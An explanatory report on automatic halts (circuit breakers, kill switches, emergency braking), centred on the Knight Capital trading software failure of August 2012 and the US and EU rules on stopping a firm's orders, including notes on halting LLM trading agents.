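# Automatic circuit breakers in algorithmic trading and self-driving vehicles, with the Knight Capital failure of 2012

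## What an automatic halt is and why its speed matters

Computer programs do much of the buying and selling in financial markets, and in some cities they drive taxis. Both kinds of program can do serious harm before a person notices a problem. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, according to *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Exchanges, brokers, regulators and car makers have built mechanisms that automatically stop trading or driving when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. In markets, these mechanisms are usually called circuit breakers, after the electrical device. Vehicles have several counterparts, including automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when the car's sensors and software predict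 a collision.

### The five parts of a halt

The simplest model is the household circuit breaker, which measures the current flowing into one circuit of a house. Its trigger condition, meaning the measurement, threshold and time window that together start a halt, covers two cases. A very large current, such as one from a short circuit, releases a magnetic latch with no deliberate delay. In a common type of breaker, this happens at three to five times the rated current. A smaller overload heats a metal strip, which bends until it releases the same latch, so a mild overload can continue for longer than a severe one. The breaker cuts power to that circuit only. Unlike a blown fuse, it doesn't need replacing, but the circuit stays off until someone pushes the lever back.

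The same five parts describe halts in markets and on roads:

| Part | Household breaker | Market-wide circuit breaker | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Current in one circuit | Fall in a broad share index | Distance and closing speed to an object ahead |
| Trigger condition | Current far above the rating, or somewhat above it for long enough | Fall reaches a set percentage | Collision predicted within a set time |
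| What it stops | Power to that circuit | All trading on the market | The car's forward motion |
| State it leaves | Circuit dead | No trades; investors keep whatever they held | Car slowed or standing in its lane, driver still in charge |
| How operation resumes | Someone resets the lever | After a fixed pause, or on the next trading day | The driver drives on |

Rule-makers have often neglected the last two rows. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that an overseer be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

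### Halt latency

Halt latency is the time from the start of a fault until the harmful activity stops. It has three parts: detection, which ends when a measurement shows the fault; decision, which ends when a person or a rule calls for a stop; and execution, which ends when the stop takes effect. Even an electrical circuit breaker takes time to execute a stop, because current keeps flowing across the gap as an arc after the contacts separate. A typical breaker takes 30 to 150 milliseconds from tripping to extinguish the arc.

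Any of the three can account for most of the latency. In a case Perez recounts, almost all of it came from the decision. A man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. The stop button was marked, within reach, and would have worked at once, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed it until a transit employee came. The man died ten days later.

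The loss from a trading fault is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time until trading halts. Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or about $9.8 million a minute ($163,000 a second). At that average rate, a halt after five minutes would have held the loss to about $49 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate may not have been constant. A firm that accumulates unwanted shares also doesn't know how much it has lost on them until it sells them, which may be hours after the halt.

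For a vehicle, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) each second of delay adds 30 metres. The second term does not depend on the delay: with hard braking at 7.5 m/s², it is 60 metres. Suppose that a lorry is standing across the lane 90 metres ahead.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the lorry |
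|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 75 m | Car stops short |
| 1.1 s | 33 m | 93 m | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 105 m | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 135 m | 26 m/s (94 km/h) |

A delay of up to one second does no harm in this example. Each further tenth of a second takes away three metres of braking distance, so the car hits with another 5% of its original kinetic energy. Harm on the road therefore also grows in proportion to the delay, but only once that one-second margin is used up. A faulty trading program has no such margin and can lose money from its first bad order.

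The delays in the table are human ones. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American traffic engineers, divides a driver's reaction into detection, identification, decision and response, and puts most measured values between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Road designers use the upper figure because it covers most drivers in most highway conditions, but typical times are shorter. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis*, a study of a pedestrian-detection system, gives an average of about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds under normal driving conditions. In the braking experiments behind *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers who met an unexpected object took about 1.1 seconds on average.

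Automation can remove only part of a vehicle's stopping distance. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, a simulator study, divides reaction time into a human part and a technical part, which includes the delay between pressing the pedal and the vehicle's first response. An automatic system replaces the human part with its own sensing and computing time. The brakes still need time to act, and the braking distance, v²/(2a), does not change.

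People take far longer to diagnose a software fault than to brake. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose system has more than 200,000 small interlinked services, needed about 52 minutes on average to find the root cause of a failure. The paper also reports that an AI tool cut that time to 11.8 minutes. Knight's system was different and much smaller, so the comparison is loose, but the whole Knight episode lasted less than 52 minutes.

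The benchmark study *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) lists the usual stages of a software incident as detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, with engineers choosing a remedy to fit the cause they have found. A circuit breaker reverses the last two stages by acting on a symptom, such as too much current or too many orders, and leaving the diagnosis for afterwards. Most of its speed comes from not waiting for a diagnosis, but so does its main weakness, since a harmless event can produce the same symptom.

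### Missed halts and false halts

An automatic halt system can miss a real fault and let it continue, or it can trigger a false halt when nothing dangerous is happening. For any given measurement, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. An electric motor draws a brief surge of current when it starts, and a breaker that tripped at any excess would cut the power each time. The breaker's metal strip reacts slowly enough to let the surge pass, but it also takes longer to respond to a real overload. In any system, waiting for confirmation reduces false halts but adds latency.

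In principle, a system should halt when the expected harm from carrying on exceeds the expected harm from stopping. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm from carrying on if it is, and C the harm from stopping if it is not. Stopping is the better choice when p·H > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). If a false halt does a hundredth as much harm as a missed one, the system should stop at a probability of about 1%. If the two do equal harm, it should wait for 50%. Designers rarely know these numbers well, and in markets and on roads, false halts and missed halts often harm different people.

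Choosing a better measurement can reduce both errors at the same time. Jiang and colleagues describe a Kuaishou service with one heavily used function, handling 680,000 requests a second, and a minor one handling 1,600. When nine in ten requests to the minor function failed, the overall success rate of the service stayed above 99%, so an alarm based on that rate would not have gone off. Similarly, an exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway trading program that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly.

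The harm done by a false halt varies greatly with the setting. Stopping an escalator usually does little harm, though Perez notes that an abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks, until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A sudden shutdown is much riskier at a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and stopping it can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed sequence, and machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from a controlled stop that cuts power at the end. On a railway, a halted train also blocks the trains behind it.

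On roads and in markets, a halt can be safe in some situations and harmful in others. A driverless taxi can usually stop safely at a kerb, but not in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. A halt can stop a trading firm from buying more shares, but it can also stop the firm from selling shares it needs to get rid of.

For AI systems in general, missed halts seem to be the more common failure. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. Where AI acted physically or autonomously, as with vehicles and robots, the missing element was mostly a technical means of stopping it. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because when a halt works in time, there is little harm to report.

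### How an order reaches an exchange

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, often with a limit on the price. An exchange collects orders and pairs buyers with sellers using a computer called the matching engine. Most investors trade through a broker, a firm that passes their orders to an exchange. A market maker, such as Knight, continually offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the small difference between the two prices. The same American share trades on many exchanges, so firms use a router, a program that decides where to send each order and may split a large one into pieces. A firm's position is the shares it holds or owes at a given moment.

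The trading firm, the broker and the exchange can each check an order before it reaches the matching engine. An order that fails one of these pre-trade controls, for instance because it is too large, never reaches the market. A kill switch cancels all of one firm's open orders and blocks new ones, and either a person or a preset limit can trigger it. Circuit breakers at the exchange affect all traders, either by pausing a single share when its price reaches the edge of a permitted band or by closing the whole market.

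Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than thirty market professionals and technology vendors in 2012. Even with so many checkpoints, every exchange they spoke to had experienced at least one runaway program, as had two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. Each check slows an order slightly, and most of the interviewed firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks. Firms need reports of completed trades to know their own positions, but while some exchanges sent these within microseconds, others sent them only at the end of the day, so just detecting a problem could take hours. The sample was small and the interviews are now fourteen years old, but they describe the industry when Knight failed.

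### Levels of driving automation

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is no automation, Level 1 is driver assistance and Level 2 is partial automation. At these levels a person is still driving, even if the car steers and brakes for long stretches. The explainer *Driving Automation Definitions* treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as the driver. SAE also goes by the expected role, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver.

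From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, it may prompt a person to take over, for example when a snowstorm begins. At Level 4, it works only within a defined area or set of conditions and must handle its own failures. If it malfunctions or is about to leave those limits, it moves the vehicle to what the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* calls a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a safe place. A Level 5 system has no such limits on where it can drive.

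SAE's levels exclude AEB because they describe sustained driving, while AEB intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. At Level 2 the driver is the main safeguard, so halt latency depends on human reaction time, with AEB as a backstop. A Level 4 taxi may have nobody in the driving seat, and the whole delay then consists of the vehicle's own detection, decision and execution times.

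### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Some of the programs that these mechanisms stop follow fixed rules. A programmer has written down what to do in each case, so a failure means that the rules were wrong or that the wrong code was running. Knight's software was of this kind. Other programs are learned models, which derive their own rules from large sets of examples. In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020), a law professor, uses driverless cars as the leading example and notes that it is hard to predict what a learned model will do in a situation it has rarely encountered, and hard to explain its behavior afterwards. Allen expected finance to move toward learned models too.

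The newest kind is the LLM trading agent, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Such an agent can act on news reports as well as prices, so a false report can mislead it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) estimates that a sufficient reaction time ranges from under 0.1 milliseconds in high-frequency trading to about 10 seconds in daily trading. One well-known design, TradingAgents, takes over 240 seconds per decision, so a halt that has to wait for the model's next answer will come too late for both kinds of trading.

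The three kinds have not received the same protection. Pre-trade controls and exchange pauses act on orders and prices, so they apply to every trader, human or program, but their designers had people and fixed-rule programs in mind. In vehicles, a learned model often recognises pedestrians or plans the route, and engineers commonly add a simpler mechanism that can brake or override it. For LLM trading agents, evidence about automatic halts comes mainly from simulated markets. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and found that none described a halt that could act without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

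In May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to place share orders. The agent can use only the money in a separate account, which limits the possible loss but does not halt trading. Customers are notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap, but they still have to notice a fault and decide to stop the agent themselves. Robinhood warns in its disclosure that such strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". By September 2026 the company had reported more than 150,000 of these accounts, according to Wang and Saxena, although a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers appeared to use theirs mainly for research.

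## The Knight Capital failure of August 2012

Like Robinhood's agents, Knight Capital's order router depended on people to stop it, although Knight was a professional firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings, so no court tested them, but they fit most of what reporters had learned at the time.

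### The fault in the router

Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's trading system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 100 shares each, after which it had to stop sending child orders for that parent.

Until 2003 Knight used a function in SMARS called Power Peg. According to the SEC, Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. The counter was a simple automatic halt, with the size of the parent order as its threshold. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application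 could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would not stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but the defect did no harm for seven years because nobody used the function.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors' orders by offering them better prices. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the scheme, to replace Power Peg, and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. This was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server. Knight began installing the update in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that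 required a check.

The failure did not involve machine learning. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, called it an "infrastructure problem" rather than a failure of quantitative trading tools, in an interview quoted in Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. Writers on AI have nevertheless cited the case. The Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* presents it as a warning about AI in finance and blames "testing software" that Knight's algorithm activated by mistake, but the SEC described that software, Power Peg, as a discontinued trading function. A learned model could also flood a market with orders, but Knight's failure is evidence about old code, installation and missing limits, and offers little evidence about how learned models behave.

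### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS began processing some orders for early trading and an internal system began e-mailing a group of employees. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", which correctly identified the system and the code at fault. Employees had been sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The SEC found that nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

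When the market opened, seven servers handled the new scheme's orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but could not send this information to SMARS.

Senior staff at Knight noticed within minutes that large positions were building up at the open. Duncan Niederauer, the head of the NYSE, said that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced). A Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) put the first call at about 9:35. Knight's technology staff then searched for the cause while SMARS was still connected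 to the market. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that the staff looked through eight sets of software before finding it.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but here the flag on incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not say when this happened. Trading volume suggests that the problem grew for almost half an hour. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total NYSE volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, peaked at about six times the average at 9:58, and was close to normal by 10:15.

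Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The Journal reported that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off, while the SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes. If the 9:35 call counts as detection, then detection took about five minutes of the halt latency, and deciding what to do took nearly all the rest. Several traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms normally have a command that halts trading at once. Knight's staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose the fault first.

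### Positions, losses and prices

The 212 parent orders came from small investors. SMARS generated millions of child orders from them, which led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the formal order gives it as the number of executions. Knight ended up "long" about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, meaning it owned shares it did not want, and "short" about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them.

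| | Total | Average per second over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | More than 4 million | About 1,500 |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million | About 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, long and short | About $6.65 billion | About $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $461.1 million | About $171,000 |

The next day, Knight announced its first estimate of the loss, the familiar figure of $440 million. In its quarterly results, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the total to $461.1 million before tax, consisting of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. This total was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. Knight lost money partly because its own buying had pushed up the prices it paid and its own selling had pushed down the prices it received. It then had to get rid of the shares quickly, and Goldman Sachs agreed to take them at a discount.

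The SEC found that in 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* that Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9% within minutes, while Harley-Davidson fell 12%. Wizzard Software, a tiny company, went from $3.50 to more than $14. Other investors who traded during those 45 minutes got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling. Someone who sold Wizzard gained at the buyer's expense, and the buyer was not always Knight.

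### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

Most of Knight's controls acted before an order reached SMARS. The customer interface, the order-management system and the system that executed customers' orders inside the firm all had checks for erroneous orders. But the 212 parent orders were correct, and the error arose later, inside SMARS. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no procedure for halting SMARS when its output was abnormal.

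A price cap did apply to the child orders. A buy order could not be priced more than 9.5% above the best offer when SMARS received the parent, and a sell order could not be priced more than 9.5% below the best bid. But the cap exempted orders that Knight received before the open for a stock's opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that type. Even without the exemption, SMARS could have kept buying any stock whose price had moved by less than 9.5%, because the cap limited price and not quantity.

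Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the gross position (long plus short holdings) of its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Power Peg's surplus trades went into this account. Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit, but the orders continued because no automated control enforced it. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would block new orders. Some trading groups had their own position limits, but these did not include the exposure from unfilled orders.

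That left PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk, which displayed positions only after trades were made. It could not block an order, and it did not generate alerts when exposure grew. It didn't display the limits, so staff watching it had to know them already. Under heavy volume, PMON fell behind and showed inaccurate figures, as it did that morning. The staff who saw the 33 Account growing could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

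Knight had automatic halts in other parts of the firm. The SEC noted in a footnote that certain strategies of one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had added another automatic stop after an accident in October 2011. Its staff had run a weekend disaster drill with test data, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate live price quotes on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system to stop quoting after a single trade. It did not consider whether its other systems needed a similar stop, and the SEC concluded that its response was too narrow because it prevented only the exact problem that had just occurred.

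### How much an enforced limit would have saved

The $2 million limit allows a rough estimate of what an automatic halt could have achieved. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the 33 Account would have reached its limit in about 0.8 seconds. The table assumes the same rate throughout and a loss equal to 7% of the position.

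| Orders stop after | Unwanted position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.17 million |
| 30 seconds | $74 million | $5 million |
| 5 minutes, about when the NYSE called | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $461 million |

The assumption of a constant rate is certainly wrong, since the excess volume on the NYSE in the first minute was only about a fortieth of its peak. But even if Knight's positions had at first grown at a fortieth of their average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about 32 seconds. The 7% figure probably overstates the loss from an early halt, because a small position moves prices less and is easier to sell.

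A more serious difficulty is that delayed data would delay the halt. The estimate assumes that the control received data on each trade immediately and could block SMARS directly, but PMON was running late that morning. Child orders already at the exchanges could also have traded after the halt. At the average trading rate, a 30-second lag would have left Knight with another $74 million of shares and a loss of about $5 million, still only about 1% of what it lost. Counting outstanding orders as well as completed trades would have triggered the halt sooner. Researchers at the Chicago Fed also concluded that automatic limits could have reduced the damage. According to Markets Media, their list included caps on the number of orders in a given period, on positions during the day and on losses, along with a kill switch.

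Such a limit risks false halts. Knight's American market-making business traded about $20 billion of shares on an average day in 2012, according to Knight Capital Group, or about $850,000 a second. A $2 million limit on the whole firm would therefore equal less than two and a half seconds of ordinary business and would be useless. A limit on the 33 Account alone is much more plausible, because that account received only certain kinds of trades. The case for setting it at $2 million depends on how often the account came close to that amount on a normal day, which the SEC did not report. Suppose that each false halt cost Knight $1 million in lost business and that the limit prevented one disaster of this size in ten years. If there were one false halt a month, the limit would cost $120 million over the decade and would be well worth having, but if there were one every trading day, it would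 cost about $2.5 billion.

Industry participants raised the same concern at an SEC roundtable that October. Technology executives generally supported kill switches but did not want them to go off too easily, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012). The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that the panellists preferred several layers and thresholds, so that a switch would not cut a firm off at the wrong moment.

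For this fault, comparing the shares traded with the shares ordered would have avoided much of the dilemma. A router working correctly should never trade more shares than the parent order specifies. A control that compared the two numbers could have stopped SMARS at the first surplus trade, however much Knight normally traded, and would rarely have stopped it on an ordinary day. The SEC cited this kind of comparison as an example of what Knight lacked. It would have done the same job as the counter that Knight moved in 2005, but from outside the code that failed.

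### What the exchanges halted and cancelled

Exchanges paused trading in five stocks that morning: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that Molycorp had swung between $14.35 and $17.50 in 45 minutes, on more than twice its usual full-day volume. The pauses came from single-stock circuit breakers that regulators had introduced after the flash crash of 2010. The NYSE said the breakers had operated normally, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. But they did little to stop Knight, because they reacted to sharp price moves in one stock at a time and Knight was trading 154. When one stock was paused, SMARS could keep trading all the others. Wizzard, whose price more than quadrupled, was not on Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's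 list of paused stocks.

The NYSE then reviewed about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them, where the price had been at least 30% away from the opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the cut-offs. In Wizzard, for example, the exchange cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, so anyone who had paid $4.60 kept the shares, although they had closed at $3.50 the day before. Knight therefore had to honour nearly all its trades. Regulators had set the cancellation rules in advance because in 2010, according to Bloomberg News, market makers said that uncertainty about which trades would stand had kept them from acting.

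In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro argued that the single-stock pauses and the cancellation rules had "helped to limit its impact". That is plausible for investors in the paused stocks and for overall market confidence, but the size of Knight's loss shows that these measures did little to protect the firm itself.

Knight's failure did not trigger a market-wide circuit breaker, because the market as a whole fell very little. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, ended the day down only 0.3%. The 2010 flash crash was different. Min and Borch (2022) recount in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that the market lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. Many firms' programs were reacting to the same prices in 2010, and many traders made the fall worse by withdrawing. In 2012 one firm's software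 was at fault, and disconnecting that firm was enough to end the problem. Min and Borch, who drew on 189 interviews with people in the industry, add that in some market conditions, precautions that make sense for a single firm can make the whole market less stable. An automatic limit at Knight would have dealt with the failure of 2012, but similar limits at every firm might not prevent another crash like that of 2010.

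### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight's clients began to leave on the day of the failure, when Knight told them to send their orders elsewhere. Rexrode reported that the brokerage E-Trade and the fund manager Vanguard were still staying away the next day, and that Knight's share price had fallen from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. A broker also depends on short-term funding, and Knight Capital Group (2012) warned in a notice to shareholders that it could have lost its daily sources of funding.

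On 6 August, Getco, Blackstone, Stifel Nicolaus, TD Ameritrade, Stephens and Jefferies invested $400 million in Knight. They received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company, at $1.50 a share. The stock exchange's rules normally required a shareholder vote on such a large issue, but Knight relied on an exception for cases where a delay would endanger a company's survival. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reproduces a filing in which the company admitted that there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. The filing also stated that Knight's brokerage subsidiaries had at all times met their net capital requirements, the minimum reserves that regulators demand. The SEC later found that the failure had caused "significant net capital problems".

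Knight remained independent for less than a year after the failure. In December 2012 it agreed to merge with Getco, one of its rescuers, and the merger created KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013 (KCG Holdings, *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013). Most Knight shares were bought out for $3.75 each in cash (Finextra, *Getco takeover of Knight Capital wins regulatory approval*, 2013). That was two and a half times the rescuers' conversion price, but about 64% less than a Knight share was worth the day before the failure. The trading firm Virtu bought KCG four years later for $20 per share (Markets Media, *Virtu Closes KCG Deal*, 2017).

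In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had lost in the failure. The SEC called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The rule had been in force for a year when the router failed, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. But that assessment had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive's annual certification stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC also found that Knight had mislabelled many of the erroneous short sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares, as a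 separate rule requires. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it installed software and responded to incidents, and whether its firm-wide capital limits could automatically block an order.

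## Rules that stop one firm's orders

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, is the main American rule on stopping a single firm's orders. The European Union's counterparts are RTS 6, which covers trading firms, and RTS 7, which covers exchanges and other trading venues (RTS stands for "regulatory technical standards"). All three require automatic limits but let firms and exchanges choose most of the numbers.

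### What the rules require

Rule 15c3-5 applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar venue. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, whether the order is a customer's or the broker's own. It must also reject orders that are out of range in price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. The rule does not mention a kill switch.

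It also gives no figures. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) calls the choice of a dollar threshold a matter of "reasonable business judgment", and adds that a broker should be able to show why it chose the amount and how the limit meaningfully restricts its exposure. Manual checks are enough for an order that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the broker must use automated checks.

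RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm that trades by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of an event. RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires each venue to run its own price and size checks, limit how many orders a member can send per second, and have its own kill switch. Both regulations have applied since January 2018.

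The table lists the controls in roughly the order in which an order meets them.

| Control | Trigger | Who sets it | Effect | Speed in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks | Price, value or number of shares outside a preset range | Firm or broker, then the exchange | Blocks the order; firms may add warnings | Before the order enters the market |
| Duplicate and repetition checks | Orders that look like copies, or a strategy that has run too many times | Firm or broker | Blocks the order or switches off the system | No figure |
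| Message-rate limits | Too many orders, changes or cancellations in a given time | Firm and exchange | Stops further messages | Alerts within five seconds (EU) |
| Credit and capital thresholds | The next order would take total exposure over the limit | Broker or firm | Blocks the order | Before the order enters the market |
| Firm's kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | Firm | Cancels open orders | "Immediately" (EU) |
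| Exchange's kill switch | Member's request, erroneous duplicates or a suspension | Exchange | Cancels open orders | No figure |
| Cancellation on disconnection | The link between firm and exchange fails | Exchange | Cancels open orders | No figure |

### Limits on orders and totals

Price and size checks apply to one order at a time. Knight's router sent millions of child orders, and most would probably have passed any such check.

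Exemptions are another weakness. Knight's price cap did not cover orders meant for the opening auction. In the *Market Access Rule* section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still criticises firms for excluding certain order types from their price controls, including some orders for the closing auction.

A size check can also leave a firm with only one side of a trade. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in the UK, describes a case at Citigroup in May 2018. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent back an order for 2 million shares with no price limit.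 By the time they saw the rejected sale, the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Checks for repetition are the controls most relevant to Knight's fault. RTS 6 requires firms to count how many times an automated strategy has run. After a preset number, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm chooses the number, and choosing it is difficult for a market maker, which may properly repeat the same kind of trade thousands of times a day.

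Message-rate limits also protect an exchange's computers from overload. RTS 7 requires venues to publish their policies on these limits but lets them keep the number of orders per second secret. A firm with several connections can stay under the limit on each one while sending too many messages overall. FINRA criticises brokers that fail to count messages across all their connections.

Credit and capital thresholds apply to totals, so they can catch a large number of small orders. They work best when the total includes orders that have not yet traded. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order toward their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it, so these limits don't depend on reports of completed trades, which reached Knight's risk monitor late. Traders can still weaken a limit if they are able to change it without approval. The PRA found that some Citigroup traders had changed a limit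 on order value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required.

### Kill switches and lost connections

RTS 6 defines "kill functionality" as the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure. Guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset. The firm can do this with a button or a set of procedures. To cancel only the faulty orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, and RTS 6 requires it to track this.

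Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because its router kept sending new ones. RTS 6 deals with new orders separately, by requiring a firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. RTS 7 likewise separates an exchange's power to suspend a member from its power to cancel the member's orders. The exchange can cancel orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. A European exchange could therefore suspend a firm like Knight on its own initiative and then cancel any remaining orders.

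The five-second limit on alerts covers only detection. At Knight's average rate, a firm would build up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds and would probably lose less than $1 million. Someone then has to decide how to act on the alert, and at Knight that decision took most of the 45 minutes.

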